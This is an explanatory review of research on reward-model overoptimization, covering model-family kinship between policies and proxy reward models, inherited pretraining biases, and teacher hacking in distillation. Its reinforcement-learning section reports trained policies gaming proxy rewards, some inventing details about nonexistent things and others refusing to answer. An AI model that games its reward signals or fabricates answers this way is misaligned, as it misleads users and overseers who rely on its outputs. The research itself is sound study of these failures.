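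Their second test combined four small language models on grade-school math problems, using each model's likelihood as a score. When the weakest model, Gemma-3-1B, wrote the candidate answers, its own accuracy was 43.7%. Selecting among those answers with equal weights raised accuracy to 55.5%, the best uncalibrated best-of-n method reached 59.4%, and calibrated weights reached 62.8%. Calibration had put most of the weight on Phi-3.5, by far the strongest of the four. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers itself, calibration did no better than the best uncalibrated method.

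Using this remedy outside an experiment requires some access to the truth. That is easy to get in mathematics, where 200 reference answers are enough to grade any number of responses automatically. If people graded the responses instead, 200 responses to each of 200 prompts would require 40,000 judgments. A developer could collect fewer, but by Lee's formula, with 200 pairwise judgments they could reliably detect only win rates above about 61%.

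The weights may also go out of date. Wang and colleagues calibrate on responses from a fixed model and then select among more responses from the same model, so the proxies' errors should stay much the same. If a developer trained a policy against the calibrated combination, the policy would move toward the remaining errors, and the developer would need new oracle scores.

The other remedies also depended partly on the oracle, because researchers used gold scores to choose their settings. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty that produced the best final gold score. A developer without an oracle would have to borrow such settings from a published experiment, which is safest when the exact value matters little. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. For rubric dropout, any share from 20% to 50% did at least as well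 as no dropout in the 8B medical runs, but 60% did worse, and whether 30% or 50% worked better depended on the subject and model size.

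## Judges and policies from different model families

The oracle in most of these experiments is a language model, and it often comes from the same pretraining as the proxy or the policy. Related models may make the same errors, and an error that raises both scores equally adds nothing to the gap between them. Suppose training raises the proxy score by 2.0 points: 1.0 from answers that people would find better, 0.6 from an error that only the proxy makes, and 0.4 from an error that the oracle makes too. The oracle's score rises by 1.4 points. The experiment shows a gap of 0.6, but the proxy has overstated the improvement by 1.0.

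Gao and colleagues raised this concern about their own setup, but all their models came from one family, so they couldn't measure the effect. Shared pretraining between the policy and the proxy might also matter, because it could make the proxy easier for the policy to exploit or a better judge of the policy's writing.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new output layer that produces a score. Preference training therefore adjusts a network that already has its own tendencies.

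In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these tendencies in one-word answers. They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27 prompts of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 other prompts, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models value different things. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any preference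 training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two families shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it, and the gap between either family and Alibaba's Qwen still did not close. These results cover single words, so they don't show how differently the models would rank full-length answers.

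Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an oracle to study inherited errors indirectly. Their oracle was a reward model trained on a large set of human comparisons of summaries, and they trained ensembles on labels sampled from its predictions. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model. If the members made different mistakes, they should disagree most where their errors were largest. But disagreement predicted error only weakly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36, even with 42 members. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause but did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues' better results with separately pretrained ensembles support their suspicion.

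Neither study trained policies against related and unrelated proxies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, designed an experiment to do this.

### Varying kinship while matching accuracy

Wang and colleagues used three families of open models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The policies and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. After the same initial training on 100,000 conversations, each family's policy wrote two responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The researchers paired responses to the same prompt and dropped pairs with nearly equal gold scores, which left 111,515 pairs for training. Every proxy was trained on the same pairs, so they all saw the same amount of each family's writing.

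With 20,000 training pairs, the Qwen proxy agreed with the gold score on 86.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. A more accurate proxy is harder to exploit, so this difference could have hidden any effect of kinship. The researchers therefore cut the Qwen proxy's training data to 3,000 pairs, which lowered its average accuracy to 79.5%. But the matched proxies then differed in their amount of training data as well as their family. If the results of Christian and colleagues carry over, a proxy trained on 3,000 pairs also keeps more of what it inherited from pretraining than one trained on 20,000.

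The gold score is the average of the scores from two 8B reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series by Liu and colleagues. One is built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, and their scores have a correlation of 0.925. As a check, two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which is unrelated to the policies, compared pairs of responses in both orders. Every score is in standard deviations of the starting policies' pooled response scores, so proxy and gold scores are on the same scale.

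The researchers ran best-of-n on all nine combinations of policy and proxy family, up to n = 256, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats. Reinforcement learning takes more compute, so they limited it to the four combinations of Qwen and Llama, with three runs each. Each run had 600 steps of 512 responses and a KL penalty of 0.005.

### The share of proxy gain that the gold score does not back

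Wang and colleagues borrow their vocabulary from the economics of regulation. "Rent" is the proxy score minus the gold score, and the "capture index" is the share of the proxy gain that the gold score does not back:

unbacked share = 1 − Δgold/Δproxy

Here Δ is the change since the start of optimization. The share is negative if the gold score rises more than the proxy score, 0 if they rise equally, 1 if the gold score stays the same, and above 1 if it falls. The researchers calculate the share only when the proxy score has risen by at least 0.25, because dividing by a small gain gives unstable results.

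The Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy started with average scores of 0.50 and 0.45 from the two gold models, or about 0.48 combined. After 600 steps its gold score was 1.67, a gain of about 1.2. The unbacked share was 0.41, so the gold gain was 59% of the proxy gain, which must have been about 2.0. Roughly 0.8 points of the proxy gain were therefore not matched by a gain in the gold score.

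The share was 0.43 for the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy, 0.61 for the Llama policy with the Qwen proxy, and 0.66 for the Llama policy with the Llama proxy.

Some of this would occur even if the proxies were only noisy. The matched proxies' scores correlated with the gold score at about 0.71. When two scores both have a standard deviation of one, their correlation is also the slope of the regression line, so selecting responses that score one point higher on the proxy should raise the gold score by about 0.71, leaving 0.29 unbacked. This estimate is rough because it assumes a linear relationship, but it is close to the best-of-n results, where the unbacked shares at 4 nats were between 0.24 and 0.37. Under reinforcement learning, the share started below that range and ended above it. In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

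Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama policies' higher shares to a weaker starting policy with less real quality to gain. But a weaker policy does not obviously have less to gain, since the weaker policy in the 2022 experiment gained more from optimization than the stronger one did.

The gold scores leveled off and ended between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations below their peak, rather than collapsing as they had in 2022. In the first run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising, so nearly all the later proxy gain had no matching gain in the gold score.

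The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but the evidence is weak. In an exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But the main runs, with a penalty of 0.005, had declines of up to 0.10, so a decline of 0.067 in one run doesn't establish much about the effect of a lower penalty. A collapse might also have appeared after step 600.

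### A premium that optimization does not increase

Before any optimization, proxies scored responses from their own model family about 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. The gold models cannot have caused this difference. Both proxies score the same responses, so the gold score cancels when one proxy's rent is subtracted from the other's.

Best-of-n selection barely changed the premium, even at n = 256. With the matched proxies, the unbacked share at n = 64 was only 0.6 percentage points higher for related pairs than for unrelated ones. The amount of preference data had a much larger effect. The average unbacked share at n = 64 was 0.42 when each proxy had 5,000 preference pairs, 0.25 with 20,000, and 0.17 with 80,000.

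Reinforcement learning could be different, because the policy can learn to produce responses it would almost never have written before. Wang and colleagues compared the unbacked share under the two methods when the policies had moved 4 nats from their starting points.

| | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama policy | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The related proxy looks worse by 0.28 for the Qwen policy and better by the same amount for the Llama policy, because the Qwen proxy left more of its gain unbacked whichever policy trained against it. The average is about 0.155 for both related and unrelated pairs, so being related has no visible effect. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.10 to 0.10, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

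A fixed premium has little influence on training because optimization depends on comparisons. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the same policy, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change their ranking. The reinforcement learning algorithm (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so a constant cancels out. A shared model family could affect training only if the premium were larger for some of a policy's responses than for others. This is possible because the proxies tended to overrate responses to which their own base model assigned high probability. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that such a preference for a familiar style could inflate rewards for some pairings of policy and reward model.

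The premium does matter when a single model judges policies from different families, because it shifts the comparison. After adjusting for response quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favor responses from their own base model, but its training results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. When the reward model started from a different model, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the policy often failed to improve on standard benchmarks, even if the reward model was highly accurate.

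Different pretraining cannot explain that failure, because Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model. They differ in their later training, which Wang and colleagues kept the same across families. Both results can therefore be right, since a mismatch in later training may harm a policy even if a difference in pretraining doesn't.

### Equal accuracy and opposite habits

The two proxies used in reinforcement learning each agreed with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out pairs, but the policies trained against them learned very different behaviors. Wang and colleagues tested the finished policies on 300 ordinary factual questions and on questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", where the honest response is to admit being unable to verify the law. A Gemma 4 judge labeled the responses.

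| Policy | Proxy | Correct answers | No answer | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

(The first two percentages are for the ordinary questions and the last is for the nonexistent things.)

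Policies trained against the Qwen proxy kept answering and almost always invented details. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and explained how to look up the answer instead. None of the trained policies answered more questions correctly than before training. The unbacked share does not distinguish these behaviors, since it was 0.41 for one Qwen policy and 0.43 for the other.

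The researchers attribute these results to each policy learning what its proxy rewarded. In the starting policies' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations, while the gold score for invented details was 0.80 to 1.12 lower. The Llama proxy made no such distinction in the Qwen policy's responses. It scored invented details 0.56 higher in the Llama policy's responses, yet training against it cut that policy's rate of invention from 95% to 30%. The initial scores therefore don't fully predict what a policy will learn. The Llama proxy may have scored advice on where to look higher than either invented details or honest uncertainty.

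The results for flattery were different. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both proxies gave about the same score whether or not the response accepted it, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower for responses that did. Training did not make the policies noticeably more likely to accept the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that an error persists when a proxy merely fails to penalize it and grows when the proxy rewards it.

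They also stripped the formatting from responses and scored the text again. For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in the gap between proxy and gold scores. Under the Llama proxy, it accounted for at most 4%.

These habits may not be typical of Qwen and Llama reward models. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same two proxies, so the three runs per combination show how much training varies but not how much proxies of the same family vary. Coste and colleagues found that proxies with different random seeds could differ in whether they were overoptimized at all. The Qwen proxy was also trained on less than a sixth as much preference data as the Llama proxy, which could have affected what it rewarded.

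### Are the gold models independent?

Using two gold models from different families may not protect against the errors of either one, because both may have been trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained the whole Skywork-Reward-V2 series on the same 26 million preference pairs. Human annotators took part only in the first stage of labeling, which covered about a million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models selected or labeled the rest. Language models also wrote prompts or responses in more than 99% of the larger collection the pairs came from.

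The correlation of 0.925 cannot reveal errors that both gold models learned from these data. Suppose each gold score has a variance of one and is the sum of three independent parts: real quality, errors shared by both models, and errors unique to that model. The correlation then implies that unique errors make up 7.5% of each score's variance. It does not show how the remaining 92.5% divides between real quality and shared errors.

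The reinforcement learning experiments cover only Qwen and Llama, the same two families the gold models come from. OLMo is the cleanest test because none of the gold models belong to its family, but the researchers included it only in best-of-n. After they adjusted for the gold score, the premium for a proxy's own family remained for Qwen and Llama but disappeared for OLMo (−0.05). With only three families, it is hard to say whether OLMo is an exception.

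Wang and colleagues checked whether each gold model favored its own family. The Qwen-based model rated Qwen responses about 0.05 higher than the Llama-based model did, while the Llama-based model showed no bias toward Llama responses. The kinship results were in the same direction with either gold model alone. These checks can detect a bias toward one family, but not an error that both gold models share.

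The Gemma judges are a better safeguard because they come from outside both families and the Skywork series. They agreed with the gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 test pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other 91.4% of the time.

In one case, however, the gold score and the judges' preferences moved in opposite directions. Rewarding the Qwen policy with the lower of its Qwen and Llama proxy scores raised the final gold score from 1.67 to 1.78 and cut the unbacked share from 0.41 to 0.22. But the judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's only 61.4% of the time, down from 66.6% with the Qwen proxy alone.

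An error shared by the gold models and the proxies would produce this pattern, since both come from the same two model families. The judges may also have penalized length, since the responses averaged 728 tokens instead of 424. Only two runs used the combined proxies, and their win rates varied enough that the drop could be partly due to chance.

A judge from another family may still share errors with the models it evaluates, and a stronger judge is not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate and when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

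This makes it risky to extend the results to larger models. If errors converge across families, choosing an oracle from a different family will protect less. But Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma in their preference for "Freedom" or "Love" generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters. So families may become more alike in their factual mistakes while their values remain different. Policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters are too small to show which matters more for a proxy.

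## An oracle for distillation

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues asked whether imitating the teacher can start to make the student worse before that point, while it is still learning. They used a language model as the oracle, in the role that a gold reward model plays in preference learning, and measured the student's distance from both the oracle and the teacher throughout training. The student sometimes moved closer to the teacher and further from the oracle, but only when it trained repeatedly on a fixed set of responses.

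### The teacher as an estimate of the truth

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers and treats the teacher as an estimate of each label's true probability given the input. Most earlier work on distillation treated a faithful copy of the teacher as the goal. Ordinary training data contain one label per input, drawn from the true probabilities, while a teacher supplies an estimate of the whole distribution.

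A good estimate of the next-token probabilities reduces noise in the student's loss. Suppose three tokens could come next in a text, and the oracle gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The student's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the three losses are 0.36, 1.27 and 3.91. If the student trains on one token sampled from the oracle, its loss averages 0.99 with a standard deviation of 1.06, whereas training on the oracle's full distribution gives a loss of 0.99 every time.

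An imperfect teacher also gives the same loss every time, but that loss is biased. With teacher probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 1.61, which is 0.62 too high. Averaging the loss over just three tokens sampled from the oracle would give a slightly smaller typical error. But real text rarely contains three continuations of the same passage, so a teacher can be useful even when its errors are this large.

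Menon and colleagues turned this trade-off into a bound. For a student with fixed parameters,

average of (distilled loss − true loss)² ≤ V/N + c·D²

where N is the number of training examples, V is the variance of the distilled loss between examples, D is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and c is a constant. More examples shrink V/N but do nothing about D. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) likewise bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's mean squared error against the true probabilities.

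So the most accurate teacher is not necessarily the best one. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers the log-loss and calibration of their probabilities got worse on test images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

These results compare students after training. To find out whether a student gets worse during training, researchers need the true probabilities at every checkpoint, and getting them for text requires an oracle.

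### Two stages of training

In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment, the oracle is Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters that Google fine-tuned to follow instructions. The teachers and students are models with 77M, 250M and 800M parameters from T5, the family that Flan-T5 comes from. The prompts come from real datasets, but models generate all the responses.

In the first stage, the oracle answers a set of prompts, and both the teacher and the student train on its answers. For each model, the researchers keep the checkpoint that comes closest to the oracle on validation prompts. This is the only stage in which either model learns directly from the oracle.

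In the second stage, the student learns from the teacher on a larger set of prompts. The loss is the distillation loss described earlier.

| Dataset | Task | Prompts, first stage | Prompts, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarization | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| WMT-14 | English–German translation | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Natural Instructions | Following instructions | 100,000 | 500,000 |

(The paper's list of settings gives 100,000 first-stage prompts for XSum instead of 25,000.) The second stage runs for 50 epochs, much longer than the student needs, so that any late decline has time to appear.

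To measure the distance between two models, π and π′, the researchers sample responses from π and add up the token-level divergences:

KL_seq(π, π′) = average of Σᵢ KL(π(·|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π′(·|x, y₍<ᵢ₎))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from π, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before token i. The sum equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Computing the divergence at each position gives a less noisy estimate because it covers every token in the vocabulary, not just the sampled one.

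In the main experiments, the golden metric is KL_seq(oracle, student) and the proxy metric is KL_seq(teacher, student), both measured on held-out prompts. These metrics sum the per-token divergences over a response, while the training loss averages them. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token is therefore 2 nats for a 40-token summary.

In these terms, teacher hacking means that the proxy metric falls while the golden metric rises.

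### Three tokens

The three-token example shows how both can happen at once. Let the student move from its starting probabilities to the teacher's.

| Student's probabilities | KL from teacher to student | KL from oracle to student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.577 | 0.089 |
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 (the teacher) | 0 | 0.121 |

The student's divergence from the teacher falls to zero. Its divergence from the oracle first falls, because the student starts with too little probability on the third token, and then rises, because the teacher puts too much there. If the student moves in a straight line toward the teacher, it comes closest to the oracle when the third token's probability is 0.10. Its divergence from the oracle is then 0.005, while its divergence from the teacher is still 0.154.

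In this example the student starts closer to the oracle than the teacher is (0.089 against 0.121). Tiapkin and colleagues point out that teacher hacking is easy to produce when this happens, and that real teachers are usually better than their students. But teacher hacking doesn't require the student to start closer. If the student's third token started with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02, with the rest divided in the same proportions, the student would start 0.149 from the oracle, further than the teacher, and would still pass through the same low point on the way.

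### A U-shaped curve on repeated text

The main run distilled the 800M teacher into the 250M student on XSum. The teacher wrote one summary for each of the 200,000 prompts, and the student trained on these summaries 50 times. The golden metric formed a U when plotted against the proxy metric, because the student at first approached the oracle, then moved away from it while still approaching the teacher.

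The researchers repeated the run with online data, where either the teacher or the student wrote new responses in every epoch. Both metrics then fell throughout training, whichever model wrote the responses. The same contrast between online and repeated data appeared on the translation and instruction datasets. On repeated data, the golden metric stayed stable for the first one to three epochs.

Having the student generate the text also carries a risk. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that fall into repetitive text on which the teacher's predictions match theirs.

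The teacher's errors alone cannot explain the U-curve, in which the student trained on repeated text got worse. Students trained on fresh online data had the same teacher, with the same errors, but ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Repetition was also necessary for the decline, which makes teacher hacking look much like overfitting.

Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting by the proxy metric on held-out prompts. Overfitting would raise this metric, but it kept falling in the main run. Not every run fits the distinction. When they distilled the 800M teacher into the 77M student, the proxy metric rose slightly. They classify this as ordinary overfitting and attribute it to the large difference in size. With the 250M teacher and the 77M student, the proxy metric leveled off while the golden metric got worse. They count this as teacher hacking,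 although their definition requires the proxy metric to fall.

The U-curve might also arise because the two metrics average over different text. The golden metric uses text that the oracle wrote, and the proxy metric uses text that the teacher wrote. Since all the offline training text came from the teacher, a student might overfit in a way that shows first on the oracle's text, even where the teacher makes no mistakes. The runs with reverse KL are evidence against this explanation, because both metrics then average over the student's own text, and the golden metric still rose while the proxy metric fell. The result was similar with a Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each model with the average of the two.

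### Prompt diversity and extra responses

If repetition causes the damage, a developer can reduce it by collecting more varied text. Tiapkin and colleagues changed the offline data in two ways.

They first kept the number of responses fixed and reduced the number of prompts. Using half the prompts with two responses each, or a fifth of the prompts with five responses each, worsened the golden metric. Repetition alone can't explain this, because the student saw each response equally often in all three cases. Two summaries of the same article are more alike than summaries of two different articles, so the same number of responses contained less variety.

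They then kept all the prompts and had the teacher write two or three responses to each, which improved both metrics. They still counted an epoch as 200,000 responses on XSum, so over the full run the student saw each response about 25 or 17 times instead of 50.

Prompt diversity also mattered for following instructions, but made almost no difference in translation. The researchers suggest that the translation data, which consist of fairly short sentences, were not very diverse to begin with. Extra responses helped on all three datasets, particularly in translation.

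Mixing responses from the fixed dataset with new ones generated by the student worked as well. The training program used one source or the other for each batch.

| Share of batches with new text | Golden metric late in training |
|---|---|
| None | Rises |
| 10% | Levels off |
| 50% | No sign of teacher hacking |
| 90% | Almost the same as with new text only |

Fifty epochs on XSum use 10 million responses, so a 10% share of fresh text means generating a million new responses, five times as many as the whole fixed dataset contains. Generating three responses per prompt in advance takes only 600,000. The comparison therefore shows that the student doesn't need fresh text in every batch, but not that a small amount of fresh text is enough.

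A developer who makes only two or three passes through the data may not need any of these measures. Stopping early is the easiest remedy, provided the student has learned enough by then.

### A warning sign in the proxy metric

A developer can't calculate the golden metric, but can watch how the proxy metric falls. With online data, it followed a power law:

proxy metric = A·k⁻ᵇ

where k is the number of epochs and A and b are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log A − b log k, a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. On repeated data, the curve left this line at about the time the golden metric began to rise. Tiapkin and colleagues propose this as a way to detect teacher hacking without an oracle.

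For instance, suppose the proxy metric falls from 8 nats after one epoch to 4 nats after four epochs. The exponent b is then ½, and the metric should reach 2 nats after sixteen epochs. If it is still at 3 nats, the developer has reason to suspect a problem.

This sign is imperfect, because a student can also leave the line when it reaches the limit of its capacity or when the learning rate is too low. The proxy metric also doesn't show how serious the damage is. In the diversity experiment, reducing the number of prompts made the golden metric worse while the proxy metric stayed almost the same. The researchers also had online runs for comparison, but a developer who could run those could simply use the online student.

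### Splitting the gap in two

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, give an exact formula for the difference between a student's true error and its imitation error. Write o, t and s for the outputs of the oracle, the teacher and the student. The true error is half the average of (o − s)², and the imitation error is half the average of (t − s)². Since o − s = (o − t) + (t − s),

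(o − s)² − (t − s)² = (o − t)² + 2(o − t)(t − s)

Averaging and halving gives

true error − imitation error = teacher error + average of (o − t)(t − s)

where the teacher error is half the average of (o − t)². The last term is negative when the student differs from the teacher in the same direction as the oracle does. Such differences are useful, and a perfect copy of the teacher has none, so its true error equals the teacher error.

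Here is the three-token example again, with squared differences added over the tokens.

| Student's probabilities | Imitation error | Teacher error | Cross term | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.0624 | 0.0300 | −0.0840 | 0.0084 |
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.0156 | 0.0300 | −0.0420 | 0.0036 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.0300 |

The first three numbers in each row add up to the fourth. Halfway to the teacher, the imitation error has dropped to a quarter of its original value, but the cross term has only halved. If the student has covered all but a fraction λ of the distance, its true error is

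0.0624λ² − 0.084λ + 0.03

which is lowest at λ = 0.67, a third of the way there. As λ approaches zero, λ² shrinks faster than λ. On a straight path, the true error therefore always rises over the last stretch if the cross term is negative, because the student loses the useful differences faster than it gains from better imitation.

The identity carries over to the forward KL divergence that Tiapkin and colleagues used. Writing o(y), t(y) and s(y) for the probabilities of a response y, the golden metric minus the proxy metric is

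KL(o‖t) + Σ (o(y) − t(y)) log(t(y)/s(y))

For the student's starting point in the example, this is 0.121 − 0.609 = −0.488, which matches 0.089 − 0.577.

When the proxy metric falls, the golden metric can rise only if the cross term rises by more than the proxy metric falls, because the teacher doesn't change during training. Plausibly, the student learned some useful differences from the oracle's text in the first stage, and many passes over the teacher's text then replaced them with arbitrary ones. This is a guess, because Tiapkin and colleagues do not measure the cross term.

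The golden metric fell for 50 epochs in the online runs, but the identity also suggests that it might still rise if a student got close enough to its teacher. A 250M student may never get that close to an 800M teacher, in which case the possible rise wouldn't matter in practice.

### A teacher that lacks part of the task

Hara and Hino applied their identity to a model small enough to analyze mathematically. In the true network, the teacher and the student, each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of the units divided by the square root of their number. Every unit of the true network also responds, with strength δ, to an additional factor in the input. The teacher has as many units as the true network but does not respond to this factor.

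The student trains on new inputs at every step, and each update depends only on the difference between its output and the teacher's. Neither output contains the missing factor. Changing δ therefore does not affect the student's training or its imitation error, while the true error increases with δ. Hara and Hino prove both statements and also show that the gap between the two errors grows with δ at a rate roughly proportional to the number of units in the true network, because the units all share the missing factor and their errors add up.

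They calculated the results for true networks with 2 to 12 units and students with 1 to 8. With 12 true units, the gap was zero at δ = 0 and about 0.27 at δ = 0.15. By comparison, the imitation error was about 0.34 for a one-unit student of the 12-unit teacher and fell to about 0.09 for larger students. Enlarging the student barely changed the gap because, in their formulas, about 0.23 of the 0.27 comes from the difference in variance between the true network's output and the teacher's, which does not depend on the student.

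The gap is zero at δ = 0 even though each of the teacher's units has its own random component, which makes the teacher differ from the truth. The student doesn't learn those components in this simplified model, so the cross term cancels the teacher error exactly. The researchers expect a small positive gap in a fuller model, where the student could copy some of the random components.

Hara and Hino's advice depends on which error is large. If the student imitates the teacher well but the gap is wide, the developer should improve the teacher. If imitation is poor and the gap is narrow, a larger student should help. Following this advice requires an estimate of the gap, which they suggest getting by testing the teacher against references outside the distillation process.

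The central result is nearly true by construction, because the student cannot learn what its training signal doesn't contain. But it does show the limit of the online remedy, since the gap remains even though every training input in this model is new. Training on fresh text can keep a student from drifting away from the oracle, but the student still can't learn what the teacher lacks. Random errors are easier to overcome. Hara and Hino cite earlier work on linear models in which a student with a well-chosen learning rate could outperform a noisy teacher.

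The model explains why a student's true error can remain high after successful imitation, but it does not reproduce the U-curve in the T5 experiment, where the error fell and then rose again.

### How realistic is the T5 oracle?

All the models in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment belong to the T5 family. The teacher has the same architecture as the oracle and similar pretraining, so it can probably approximate the oracle better than any teacher can approximate human writers. The student can also nearly match the oracle, at least compared with the real task. This probably makes the teacher's errors unrealistically small and the experiment too optimistic.

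Training the teacher and the student on the same oracle text may have the opposite effect, because the student may have learned things that its teacher hasn't. In practice, developers usually choose a teacher because it is much better than the student, so the student has fewer useful differences to lose. The experiment never varies the oracle, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, ran a similarly structured experiment on a more recent type of model. T5 uses one network to process the prompt and another to generate the response, while most current language models use a single network for both. The oracle was SmolLM2, a single-network model with 1.7B parameters, which generated 10 million texts of up to 512 tokens, each starting with the word "The". They trained a 360M-parameter teacher on these texts for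 five epochs, starting from random weights. The teacher then generated 10 million texts, on which they trained a 135M-parameter student for one epoch.

The researchers varied the teacher's sampling temperature, where values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely and the teacher's text less varied. They then calculated "precision", the average log-probability that the oracle gives to the student's text, and "recall", the average log-probability that the student gives to the oracle's text. For both measures, values closer to zero are better.

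| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| From the oracle | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| From the teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

Cha and Cho conclude that distillation trades coverage for quality. Recall is directly comparable with the golden metric, because two students differ in recall by the same amount as in forward KL from the oracle. Recall was only 0.03 nats lower for a student that learned from the teacher at temperature 1.0 than for one that learned from the oracle. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 widened the gap to 0.33 nats.

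Precision is less informative because it rewards a lack of variety. In the three-token example, the oracle's own text has a precision of −0.90, while a student that always chose the first token would score −0.51. A higher value may mean the student writes better text or only that it repeats the most probable phrases, so the gain from −5.60 to −0.79 doesn't show that the student moved closer to the oracle.

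The results suggest that a teacher's errors can do little harm outside the T5 family when the student sees each text only once. But the experiments didn't test for teacher hacking, which appeared in T5 only after several epochs, and the non-T5 models all belong to a single family.

In both experiments, the true objective is the oracle's distribution over texts. A student can move away from the oracle by summarizing an article correctly in words the oracle would rarely choose, or move toward it by reproducing the oracle's factual mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between distributions and did not grade the summaries or translations, so a rise in the golden metric does not establish that a reader would find the student's answers worse.

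## Answer keys as the ground truth in distillation

Some tasks have a more reliable ground truth than a language model's output. Mathematics competitions, for example, publish their answers, and a short program can compare the student model's final answer with the published one. This gold score does not depend on any model's biases, but it measures only correctness, and only in tasks where a program can check the answer.

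The program also checks only the last line of a solution. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a small set of solutions by hand and found three where a trained student reached the right answer by an invalid derivation. The program had missed valid solutions to two other problems.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

An earlier experiment used withheld labels to study supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model took the place of the people:

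1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

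If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

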